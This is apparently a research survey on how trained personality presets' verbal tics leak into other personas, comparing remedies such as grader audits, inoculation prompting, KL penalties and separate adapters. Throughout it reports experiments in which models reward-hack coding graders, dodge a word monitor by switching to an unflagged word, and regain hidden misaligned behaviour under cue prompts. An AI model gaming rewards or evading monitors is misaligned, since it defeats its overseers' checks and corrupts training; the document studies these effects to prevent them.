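After its model had picked up the habit of mentioning creatures, OpenAI compared the scores of answers with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin" and found that its Nerdy reward favoured the answers with them. A developer can make the same comparison before training. The model answers each question many times under the preset's prompt, and a program lists the words that appear more often in the higher-scoring answers to a question than in the lower-scoring ones. For each suspect word, an AI model then rewrites answers that contain it, replacing only that word with a plain equivalent. If the grader consistently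 gives the originals higher scores, it is rewarding the word itself and not just the playfulness around it.

The share of pairs in which the original wins matters more than the average gap in scores, because GRPO can turn a tiny but consistent preference into a full-sized update. An unbiased grader would prefer the original half the time. The developer needs about 190 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 780 pairs for a share of 55%. If only 0.4% of the answers contain the word, collecting 780 of them would take 195,000 rollouts, so for rare words it is more efficient to insert the word into plain answers. The edited answers must read naturally, or the grader may score them lower for clumsiness.

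OpenAI's audit shows that such a comparison can expose a faulty reward once a habit is common. We can fairly safely infer that it would also work beforehand, since a grader's preference for a word doesn't depend on how often the model uses it. The bigger weakness is that the untrained model may never produce the phrase that later becomes a tic, so the developer should repeat the check during training.

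The arguments for the other changes to the reward come from the mechanism, not from experiments on presets. One change is to cap the style reward, so that an answer earns nothing extra once it is playful enough. In the bread example, six plain answers scored 0.60 and two with gremlins scored 0.80. A cap of 0.70 halves the gap, but the advantages stay at −0.58 and +1.73 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A cap of 0.60 makes all eight scores equal, so the answers with gremlins gain no advantage. A cap therefore works only if ordinary good answers reach it. The drawback is that an excellent joke then earns no more than an adequate one.

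A gate like Microsoft AI's stops the style reward from making up for an unsafe answer, but it doesn't stop that reward from reinforcing a harmless tic. A developer could add a narrower gate that withholds the style reward when a judge finds that a metaphor explains nothing. Unlike a list of banned words, this gate would catch "imp" as well as "goblin". However, the judge would have to tell a useful metaphor from a decorative one, which is difficult.

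The developer can also penalise the preset's style under the default persona. Penalising the tic alone does little there, because the model produces it too rarely for the grader to see. A penalty on whimsical metaphors in general would apply 400 times as often if 2% of default answers contained one and 0.005% contained the tic. This broader penalty would reduce the tic if the same weights make both more likely. But Quirky also depends on those weights, so the penalty may leak into Quirky and make it dull. Once the developer knows the word, penalising it under Quirky is more efficient because it is common there.

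### Asking for the unwanted habit during training

Changing the training prompt takes less work than rebuilding a grader. One way to do this is inoculation prompting, which two research groups independently proposed in October 2025. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, trains as usual, and then removes the request.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated the method with mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both. They then trained again on the same questions and answers, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When they removed the prompt and asked general questions, the model almost never replied in Spanish but still often used capitals.

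The likely reason is that the prompt leaves the model little to learn about when to use Spanish. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the log-odds of a habit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. A prompt that raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 99% therefore cuts the push by a factor of 99. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so they still get nearly the full push.

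The method also works when only some of the examples show the unwanted habit. GPT-4.1 replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% after training on answers that were half Spanish and half French. When Tan and colleagues added the request for Spanish to only the Spanish half of the training examples, the trained model reliably replied in French.

They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. This training normally makes the model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The prompt prevented most of that misbehaviour, though the model still wrote insecure code. A control prompt with very similar wording, which described a model that writes code but didn't mention errors, did not help. So the protection came from describing the behaviour, not merely from training and testing under different prompts.

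#### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Tan and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. The main result for reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who tried inoculation prompting in Anthropic's production training in 2025. For this purpose, a developer might state in the prompt that reward hacking is allowed on coding tasks. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. Dubiński and colleagues add that the models in that experiment reasoned in writing before they answered, and that the graders saw only the final answer.

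The 75–90% figure refers to the wider misbehaviour, not the hacking. For presets, this result suggests that inoculation can stop a broad disposition from spreading, but it is weaker evidence that inoculation can stop a single word from spreading. In a much smaller experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model trained with an inoculation prompt cheated in 23.3% of answers under the default prompt, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training, but the results varied widely between runs.

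Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because a reward can only strengthen a habit that appears in the rollouts, whereas imitation pushes hardest on a habit that the model rarely shows. With GRPO, the group must also include some rollouts with the habit and some without it. The table shows what happens, in groups of eight rollouts, when an inoculation prompt raises the starting rate of a tic that the grader favours.

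| Rate of the tic under the training prompt | Groups containing both kinds of answer | Log-odds still to gain before the rate reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 3.2% | 12.4 |
| 50% | 99.2% | 6.9 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0 |

With a weak prompt that raises the rate from 0.4% to 50%, nearly every group can reinforce the tic. This could make the problem worse in a short training run, though the prompt should still help in a long one because the model has less left to learn. Similarly, Riché and colleagues note that an inoculation prompt can lead the model to explore unwanted strategies during reinforcement learning. By this reasoning, the developer should use a prompt that produces the tic almost every time or not inoculate at all.

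#### Why the Nerdy prompt did not contain the goblins

Creature mentions in OpenAI's models rose without the Nerdy prompt as well as with it. This conflicts with the logic of inoculation, which implies that a preset's style should largely disappear without its prompt if the model was always prompted to use that style during training.

The most natural explanation is that the prompt asked for playfulness but not for creatures. None of the passages OpenAI has published mentions creatures, and a prompt seems to inoculate only against what it elicits. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by measuring how strongly various instructions brought out an unwanted behaviour before training, then how well each instruction protected against it. The correlation between the two was 0.57 for cheating on coding tests, 0.57 for endorsing wrong solutions, 0.69 for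 abusive replies, and 0.90 for a misleading shortcut in rating restaurant reviews. In a fifth case, elicitation could not be used to predict protection, because the model had never learned to follow instructions and none of the prompts made it cheat.

One of their experiments closely resembles the Nerdy case. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on answers that praised the user and confirmed the user's solution. Adding an instruction to praise the user during training made the trained model praise less, but it still endorsed wrong solutions. The prompt inoculated the model only against the behaviour it named, so a request for playfulness might not reduce the mentions of goblins.

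Wichers and colleagues express the idea in a formula. The change in a trait once the prompt is gone is

*k* × (level reached in training − level the prompt already produced),

where *k* is the share of the training effect that carries over. Suppose, with invented figures, that Nerdy training raises the share of playful answers from 80% to 90% and the share with a creature from 0.4% to 15%. The odds of a playful answer grow 2.25-fold, while the odds of a creature grow about 44-fold. If the same fraction of both changes in log-odds reaches the default persona, users will notice many more creatures and hardly any more playfulness.

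Wichers and colleagues estimated this fraction, *k*, for eight traits, including playfulness, empathy and brevity, and found it was consistently close to 1. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers to requests such as "Write a playful response", and nearly all of what the model learned under that request also appeared under a plain one. But the two requests differed by one word, whereas a preset's prompt can run to several paragraphs.

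There is also evidence that the prompt's wording doesn't fully explain the leak. In Zhao and colleagues' small models, the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt mostly confined the goblin habit, although it doesn't ask for goblins either. A distinctive prompt can evidently confine a habit without describing it. The lack of a request for creatures can explain why the Nerdy prompt gave no special protection against them, but the size of the leak must depend on other things, such as the model's training history.

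A prompt can also inoculate against a trait it doesn't name if the model already associates the prompt with that trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, but "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. A prompt describing a nerdy character might likewise inoculate against mentions of goblins if the model already associated the two, but not reliably.

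OpenAI could test the explanation by training the Nerdy preset twice, with and without a prompt line asking for goblins and gremlins in metaphors, and leaving that line out of the released prompt. If the wording matters, creatures should be rarer in both Nerdy and default answers after training with the line. The developer has to know about the tic in advance to use this method, which is another reason to check the grader first. The method may also suppress something the developer wants. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated against playfulness while trying to teach empathy, the model failed to learn empathy, probably because playful answers also tend to be warm.

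#### Prompts that bring the habit back

An inoculated model can still show the habit when its input contains cues related to the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues studied which prompts revive harmful advice in models inoculated with Tan and colleagues' "evil assistant" prompt. That prompt made misaligned answers more common again, and so did less direct ones, such as requests for unusual tips.

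The hidden states that best predicted which prompts would do this came from a layer roughly in the middle of the smaller model for harmful advice, but from one close to the output for writing in capitals. A developer looking for a verbal tic might therefore start with the late layers, though two behaviours in one family of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

Dubiński and colleagues show that a prompt can bring out the trained behaviour even if it only loosely resembles the inoculation prompt used in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time on questions in the same format as those answers. With inoculation, the behaviour almost disappeared in nine of ten training runs when there was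 no system prompt. But "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in up to 90% of answers in some runs and in none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that negating an inoculation prompt, or replacing its key word with a synonym, often still brings out the behaviour.

Inoculation during Nerdy's training would therefore probably protect Default better than it would protect Quirky, whose prompt also calls for playfulness. An instruction not to mention goblins, like the one OpenAI added to Codex, might even make an inoculated model more likely to mention them, so the developer should test such instructions too.

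Reinforcement learning may reduce this problem because the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt later produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar but harmless prompts no longer produced any misaligned replies. But in another experiment, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers made little difference.

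### Choosing the training data

A developer can also train the model on examples of how it should behave when the preset is off. Zhao and colleagues saved answers that the original model had written without a system prompt, then included them while training a habit under "You are a helpful assistant". Habits trained under this prompt spread most readily to other prompts. Each cell gives the rate of the habit under that prompt, and then the average rate under other prompts.

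| Model and habit | Habit training only | With saved default answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0%, 39.4% | 62.7%, 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1%, 50.5% | 64.7%, 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0%, 69.5% | 85.1%, 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9%, 87.1% | 86.7%, 25.0% |

The saved answers cut the spread of goblins by about 90% without weakening the habit where the researchers were training it. They also protected prompts without saved answers, and the researchers didn't need to know which habit to look for. These results come from supervised fine-tuning. The method preserves the default persona's existing habits, including any mentions of goblins, so developers should check the saved answers before using them.

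Adding harmless data does not by itself prevent leakage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model seemed almost entirely well behaved, but when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% of them were misaligned. It had apparently learned to associate bad behaviour with anything that looked like code. If all of Quirky's training questions are about cooking and all of Default's are about work, the model may similarly associate Quirky's tics with cooking. Using the same questions under both prompts would leave the prompt as the only reliable difference, though this remedy is an inference from the experiment.

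#### Combining clean examples with inoculation

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. In each of six experiments, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, most training answers showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and only 5% showed the wanted trait alone. The researchers placed the clean 5% under a variety of ordinary prompts, including some that rejected the unwanted trait, and inoculated only the rest, whereas ordinary inoculation adds the same request to every example. They also repeated the clean examples to bring them up to 25% of the training.

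The unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation in all six experiments, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. In an experiment where the unwanted trait was a poetic style, putting the clean answers under a single helpful-assistant prompt, without repeating them, caused more leakage than ordinary inoculation, but using varied prompts reduced the leakage. For a preset, the equivalent would be to place good answers without the tic under the prompts of several other presets, not only under Default.

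#### Filtering answers before reuse

A developer who reuses rollouts to train the next model has to decide which ones are clean. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately made both kinds of mistake and found that leakage rose substantially when they treated tainted answers as clean, but changed little when they inoculated clean answers unnecessarily. A filter should therefore be strict about which answers it accepts as defaults.

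A developer can filter strictly without deleting every answer that mentions a creature, by keeping doubtful answers in the training data under a system prompt that asks for creature metaphors and using only the clearly clean ones as default answers. OpenAI reports filtering out creature words but not how well this worked. In the earlier example of reused answers, the tic's rate in the data was 0.032%, compared with an original default rate of 0.005%, so a filter would have to catch about 84% of the tics to return to the original rate. A filter that uses a list of known words would also miss tics that nobody has noticed.

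#### When the personas become too weak

Measures that make a model behave similarly under every prompt carry the opposite risk of weakening the presets. *PerMix-RLVR* shows that training for correct answers can have this side effect. Llama-3.1-8B's score for staying in character on PersonaGym fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after GRPO training on school mathematics questions without persona prompts.

Their explanation is that a reward for correctness also selects among styles. In their simplified model, training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of a style by an amount proportional to

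1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)μ,

where μ is how often answers in that style are correct. Take β = 0.5 and two equally common styles, a plain one that is right 80% of the time and a childlike one that is right 40% of the time. After training, the plain style accounts for 63% of answers and the childlike one for 37%, although the grader never looked at style. The researchers also compared existing models told to act as a kindergartener while solving mathematics problems. An AI judge found Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than the much larger Qwen3-32B, which had undergone this kind of reinforcement learning, in 50.2% of pairs, and less so in 33.0%. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled training run is better evidence.

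The remedy was to add a randomly chosen persona prompt to each mathematics question while still rewarding only the correct answer. The score for staying in character rose to 3.41, above its starting level. Accuracy also depended less on the persona. On a harder set of mathematics problems, it ranged from 41.0% under the worst persona to 48.6% under the best, compared with 34.0% to 49.6% after ordinary training.

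The experiment did not measure whether a verbal habit spreads from one persona to another. Varied prompts could make such spread more likely if the grader also rewarded style. A developer could avoid this problem by mixing the presets' prompts across mathematics and coding questions, where the grader checks only the result, and by rewarding each preset's style only under that preset's prompt.

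## Limiting leakage through penalties and separate weights

When a training run rewards answers under Quirky, the usual KL penalty limits how far Quirky's answers can move, but not how far Default's can. Zhao and colleagues' method, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), instead trains the model under one prompt while penalising changes to its default answers, which it gives without a system prompt.

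### Holding the default answers in place

For supervised fine-tuning, PPR minimises the loss

*L*(θ) = −average of log π_θ(*y* | preset, *x*) + average of KL(π₀(· | default, *x*) ‖ π_θ(· | default, *x*)),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term teaches the preset's answers. The second is zero while the default answers keep their original probabilities, and it grows as they move away. For reinforcement learning, the loss is

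*L*(θ) = *L*_RL(θ; preset) + *w* × average of KL(π_θ(· | default, *x*) ‖ π₀(· | default, *x*)),

where *L*_RL is the ordinary loss from the rewards and *w* is the weight of the penalty.

The two penalties compare the same models in opposite orders. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, so it mainly penalizes the loss of old behaviour, while reverse KL averages over the current model's answers, so it mainly penalizes new behaviour. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the starting model's default answers and 40% of the trained model's. Counting only whether the word appears, the forward KL is 0.46 and the reverse KL is 1.18. If the word had instead fallen from 40% to 1%, the two figures would swap. Zhao and colleagues chose reverse KL for reinforcement learning to discourage exploits that the starting model almost never produced.

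In their fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained models to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The forward penalty reduced the average rate of goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. Under the training prompt, the rates rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0% in Qwen and from 60.1% to 64.0% in Llama. Reward hacking was harder to confine, with its rate under other prompts falling from 69.5% to 10.7% in Qwen and from 87.1% to 24.5% in Llama.

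The penalty applied only to answers without a system prompt, yet it also protected answers under a detective prompt, a programmer prompt and others not used in training. This fits the idea that a default persona influences answers under every prompt. A developer might therefore not need a separate penalty for each preset.

One further test used an odd character, which is a better stand-in for Quirky than a helpful-assistant prompt. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice under a prompt describing a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy, and then asked it general questions. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 67.0% of the time as the homunculus and 27.7% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61.1% and 2.4%. So the method can also confine a broad disposition to an unusual character, at least when the training directly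 demonstrates that disposition.

Training on the saved default answers described earlier, or replay, approximates the same penalty with less computation. Forward KL equals a constant minus the average log-probability that the new model gives to the starting model's answers, so training the new model to imitate a stored sample of those answers reduces an estimate of it. Replay confined both habits about as well as the exact penalty did.

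#### The comparison in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues then compared four ways of training Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. Three used a programmer prompt, and the fourth, inoculation prompting, used a prompt that explained the loophole and permitted its use. The table gives averages over three runs, tested on 150 new problems.

| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Accuracy, default prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Hacking, default prompt |
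|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 45.4% | 43.3% | 49.8% | 41.8% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 23.3% |
| With PPR | 44.2% | 45.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers also tested a helpful-assistant prompt and one that forbade hacking. Averaged over all four prompts, accuracy was 39.5% before training, 44.0% after standard training, 40.3% with the ordinary penalty, 39.1% with inoculation and 44.2% with PPR. The ordinary penalty and PPR both stopped the hacking, but the ordinary penalty also prevented most of the accuracy gain, while PPR preserved it.

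The hacking result is much better supported than the accuracy result. Under the programmer prompt, PPR's accuracy is 3.5 points higher than the ordinary penalty's, about five problems out of 150, and PPR's runs varied by about that much. Hacking fell from roughly half of all answers to almost none, a drop far too large to be noise, and this held for penalty weights from 0.01 to 1. The larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

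#### Whether a wanted style would survive

The 0.2% is the most worrying figure in the table for someone training a preset. PPR was supposed to protect the default answers, but it also removed the hacking under the programmer prompt, where the grader rewarded it. Losing the cheating is fine, but if PPR did the same to Quirky's jokes, it would protect Default while removing the behavior the developer wanted from Quirky.

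Zhao and colleagues suggest that if the penalty makes hacking less likely under every prompt, the model may hack too rarely for the reward to reinforce the behavior.

The simple model of two gradients used earlier gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose the penalty keeps a habit's log-odds under Default exactly where they were. Training must then avoid any change in the weights that would move them, which leaves only part of the original update. If the two gradients are equally long and the leakage without a penalty would have been ℓ, the habit grows under the preset at

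1 − ℓ²

times its former speed. With a leakage of 0.5, the preset still learns at 75% of full speed. With a leakage of 0.9, it learns at 19%. The penalty therefore costs the preset most in the cases where it is most needed.

The starting model never produced the hacking, but a decent Quirky prompt already makes most of its answers playful, so the grader can reward many playful rollouts from the first step. Slower learning might then only mean a longer run. By the same reasoning, PPR might suppress a tic that starts out rare and leave the surrounding style intact. But no one has yet trained a preset's style with PPR and a reward, so a developer should measure the style under the preset as carefully as the leakage outside it.

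#### What the penalty misses and what it freezes

PPR does little to restrain a very rare tic directly. In the running example, the tic rises under Default from 0.005% to 0.0136%, which adds only 0.00005 to the reverse KL. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty's effect on the tic's log-odds would be more than 100 times weaker than that of a bonus of 0.20 on a tic that appears in 0.40% of Quirky answers. The goblins in the small models were far more common, so the penalty could act on them directly. It could still restrain a rare tic indirectly if the update that increased the tic also changed more common features of the default answers, such as their general whimsy.

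Like the saved answers, the penalty preserves any bad habits the default persona already has. It also penalizes improvements that every preset should share, such as clearer explanations learned under Friendly, just as it penalizes leaked jokes.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports this drawback with an ordinary KL penalty on the training data. The penalty prevented broad misalignment, but it also hindered a harmless arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Riché and colleagues applied a KL penalty to neutral conversations, which is closer to PPR, and found it the weakest of the four established methods they tested. However, they wanted one trait to spread and another not to, and a penalty on all change resists both. Resisting wanted change is less of a problem for presets, because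 a preset's style isn't supposed to spread at all. It becomes a full problem again when the developer trains presets and general skills in the same run. The natural order would be to finish improving the default persona, freeze that version as the reference, and then train the presets.

The amount of computation depends on the version of the penalty. To calculate it, the developer must run default questions through both the current model and the frozen one. If the trainable part is a small add-on, one copy of the model is enough, because the developer can switch the add-on off for the second pass, as Kaczér and colleagues did. In reinforcement learning, the current model must also generate new default answers, which takes a lot of computation. Replay requires neither the second model nor new answers, but the developer has to choose what to store.

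Kaczér and colleagues found that random harmless examples were only moderately effective against broad misalignment and made the model less coherent. The best method overall picked examples that were likely under a well-behaved model and unlikely under deliberately misaligned models, leaving out refusals. A developer could adapt this by storing the default answers that are least likely under a Quirky-trained model, since the preset's training is most likely to disturb those. Dubiński and colleagues found that good data can hide a habit without removing it, so the tests should still include playful users.

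### A separate adapter for each preset

Leakage through training requires shared weights, so a developer could give each preset its own weights. Training seven full models would be wasteful. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights frozen and adds a small set of new ones, called an adapter. In place of each large grid of weights *W*, the model uses *W* + *AB*, where *A* and *B* are two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights. If *A* and *B* are 16 numbers wide on their shorter side, together they have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many.

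Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four such adapters on a frozen Qwen3-4B: warm, impersonal, concise and thorough. Each adapter started at zero, so at first all four answered exactly like the original model. During training, an adapter wrote an answer, and a larger model explained in words what should change. The adapter then learned to match the probabilities that the frozen original gave each token when shown the persona's description and this criticism. Answers that the larger model accepted caused no update.

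An AI judge preferred this system to one that put the persona's description in the prompt, with a win rate of 61.7% on 499 requests. Both systems used the same program to choose a persona for each request, so the advantage came from the adapters. General ability hardly changed. Scores fell by 1.1 points on instruction following, 0.2 on school mathematics and 0.3 on general knowledge, and no fall was statistically significant.

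Shen and colleagues didn't measure leakage, but their design prevents leakage through updates to shared weights. Training the warm adapter changes no weight that the concise adapter or the original model uses, so the gradients of two presets don't overlap, however similar their prompts are. This holds only while the base stays frozen and each preset uses its own adapter. If the same grader scores every preset and rewards mentions of gremlins, all the adapters may learn to mention them. If the company later fine-tunes the base on Quirky's answers, every preset will pick up the habit.

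Combining adapters would presumably also bring back unwanted habits, since a mixture would carry some of each adapter's tics along with its style. ChatGPT has separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and a company might want to build these by adding adapters together. Shen and colleagues tested similar combinations. When users wanted an answer both warm and concise, a mixture had a win rate of 89% against the warm adapter and 72% against the concise one. When users wanted an answer both impersonal and concise, a mixture was barely better than either adapter alone.

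#### An adapter to hold the unwanted habit

Separate weights can also isolate a habit within one preset. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, gave a model two adapters, one permanent and one disposable. During reinforcement learning, a monitor flagged rollouts that showed a known kind of cheating. Flagged rollouts updated only the disposable adapter, while the others updated both. The researchers also trained the model with only the permanent adapter switched on, using tasks where it couldn't cheat. They deleted the disposable adapter before release.

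They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles whose grader accepted three kinds of cheating, only one of which the monitor could detect. Penalising the flagged answers stopped that kind, but the model learned another and used it in about 26% of answers. With the two adapters, the model used the detectable kind in up to 38% of answers during training. Deleting the disposable adapter reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. A control with two adapters but no monitor still cheated in about 22% of answers after the deletion. Separate weights therefore work only if training also steers the cheating into the adapter that will be deleted.

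One of the smaller experiments rewarded a verbal tic. A tiny model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the grader added 0.1 to the reward for each "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor recognised all of these words except "indeed". When flagged words were penalised, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. The two-adapter method avoided this evasion in all six toy tasks. With that method, a monitor that caught some forms of a habit was enough to suppress the others.

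That is promising for presets, because with a monitor that looks only for "goblin" and "gremlin", the method might also remove "imp". However, the toy models had only 135 million weights, and in those tasks the researchers also penalised flagged answers given with the permanent adapter alone. The developer must also know at least part of the habit in advance, and if the monitor flagged every playful metaphor, the method would remove the preset's style along with its tics.

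#### Serving and maintaining adapters

Storing a separate adapter for each preset takes little space. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes storing one base model plus *N* small adapters instead of *N* full models. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an adapter with 17.4 million weights for a model with 1.7 billion. The adapter takes up 35 megabytes, about 1% of the model's size. If Default uses the base model alone, adapters of that size for six other presets would add about 6% to the storage needed.

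Speed is a larger concern. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together, which is harder when they need different adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that the resulting delays force operators to accept fewer requests. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *LoRazor* (2026), dropping adapters partway through an answer and adjusting the software to match let a server handle up to three times as many requests, which suggests how much adapters can slow a server down. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by an average of 2.89% in relative terms, but dropping the adapter for a Quirky preset might make the answer turn plain halfway through.

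*Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving* (2025) found that loading adapters from disk is slow, but that adapters already in a server's memory add little delay. The adapters for a handful of presets should fit in memory and so avoid the slow loading, unlike thousands of adapters for individual customers.

Changing presets mid-chat is more awkward because chatbots save the results of processing earlier messages, and a new adapter would have produced different results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the server must either reprocess the conversation or leave the adapter off for the earlier text. The second option is faster, but the developer has to train the adapter to work that way.

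Maintenance may be the biggest drawback in the long run. *Heirloom* describes an upgrade in which the new base model had fewer layers, different internal connections and a larger vocabulary, so the old adapter no longer fitted. ChatGPT's Chat tab uses two models, so six presets would need 12 adapters, and the company would have to retrain them whenever it replaced the models. It might train the new Quirky on the old one's answers, which would carry the old tics forward, though only into Quirky.

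### Supplying the habit during training

Riché and colleagues replace the prompt in inoculation prompting with trained weights. They first train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted habit. They then freeze it, attach it to the model and train a second adapter on the real data, which contains both the habit and something worth learning. The first adapter already produces the habit, so training puts little pressure on the second to learn it. At release they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

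Training the second adapter with the first one present shrinks the update that would affect other prompts through overlapping gradients, but it doesn't reduce the overlap itself. Anything the second adapter learns about the habit may also depend on the first adapter, and so stop working once the first is removed.

Across nine experiments with five model families, inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more than inoculation prompting did on average, but they kept less of the wanted one. Two variants with adjustable strength kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The unwanted traits ranged from a poetic style to flattery and hate speech. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

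The adapters have a clearer advantage when a prompt can't produce the habit. In one test, the researchers trained a model on French answers written in a cipher it didn't know. No prompt could make the model use the cipher before training, so inoculation prompting failed. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

The adapters also left fewer of the hidden triggers that inoculation prompting can create. In the three experiments on this problem, the basic inoculation adapter created no new triggers, while the variant that kept most of the desired trait created several.

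A developer would have to know about the goblins before using the method against them. The remaining work would be modest, because an adapter trained on unrelated text with the unwanted trait worked about as well as one trained on closely matched text. A single goblin adapter could therefore be used in several training runs on the same base model. The method adds nothing to the cost of serving. It would suit fine-tuning a new model on reused answers, which is how goblins may have reached GPT-5.5. Riché and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the attached adapter would fill the rollouts with goblins, so the grader would score answers unlike those the released model would write.

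### Adding the personality at run time

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the model's hidden states as it writes. Lambert describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues do this with persona vectors. The model answers the same questions under prompts that call for a trait and prompts that discourage it. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

**v** = average hidden state with the trait − average hidden state without it.

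At one layer of the model, the program then replaces each hidden state **h** with **h** + α**v**. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it. This involves no training, so there is no weight update that could change the other presets. One model can serve every preset by adding a different vector for each. Each vector is the same length as a hidden state, typically a few thousand numbers.

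In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for ten personality traits. As the vector's coefficient α went from 0 to 1 to 2, a judge's score for how outgoing the model was rose from 45.4 to 85.0 to 97.7 out of 100. The score for self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, perhaps because safety training suppresses the trait. On a separate personality test, the vectors scored 9.60 and fine-tuning scored 9.61.

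The method does worse in stricter comparisons than that near tie suggests. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared vectors with prompts at the same level of coherence, because a strong enough vector can produce almost any trait if the answer doesn't have to be coherent. On three open models, the standard vector scored between 28.9 and 34.8 for the intended trait, while a prompt scored between 71.6 and 95.7. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt acts strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas the standard vector pushes equally on every token. An improved version, which learns how hard to push on each token and acts at every layer, scored between 83.9 and 96.4 and beat the prompt on all three models. It requires training, but only of the small add-on that steers the model.

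Maiya and colleagues saw the coherence problem when they steered a Llama model to be sarcastic. Its answer about vaccines broke into capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated words. Their judge rated the character-trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Combining vectors causes another problem, since *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that simply adding several together often makes them interfere with each other.

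A vector may also contain more than the intended trait. It includes every average difference between the two sets of answers, so if the model's playful answers already mention goblins, a playful vector may encourage goblins too. But this effect would disappear when the user chose another preset, because the vector would no longer be applied.

#### Vectors as a training aid

A related technique, preventative steering, adds the vector of an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards, for the same reason as an inoculation adapter. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested what else this changes by fine-tuning three open models on data that encouraged made-up facts while adding a vector for that trait. The vector affected refusals more than it affected the trait. At the highest strength, all three models still made things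 up at least 70% of the time, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one safety test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B.

That side effect was welcome, but others might not be. With a vector for flattery, Llama became slightly less safe on the same test and slightly safer on another. General knowledge and coherence barely changed throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the side effects. Each result comes from a single run. The technique looks even less dependable in reinforcement learning, where Kaczér and colleagues found that adding an "evil" vector could stop a model from learning its task at all.

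### Which route each method blocks

Penalties and separate weights mainly limit leakage through shared weights. Leakage from reused answers or a biased grader needs different remedies, so the table includes two from the previous section. Few of the experiments involved presets, so several entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Shared weights | Reused answers | A grader that favours the tic |
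|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Reduces leakage, but has little grip on rare tics | Does not block | Does not block |
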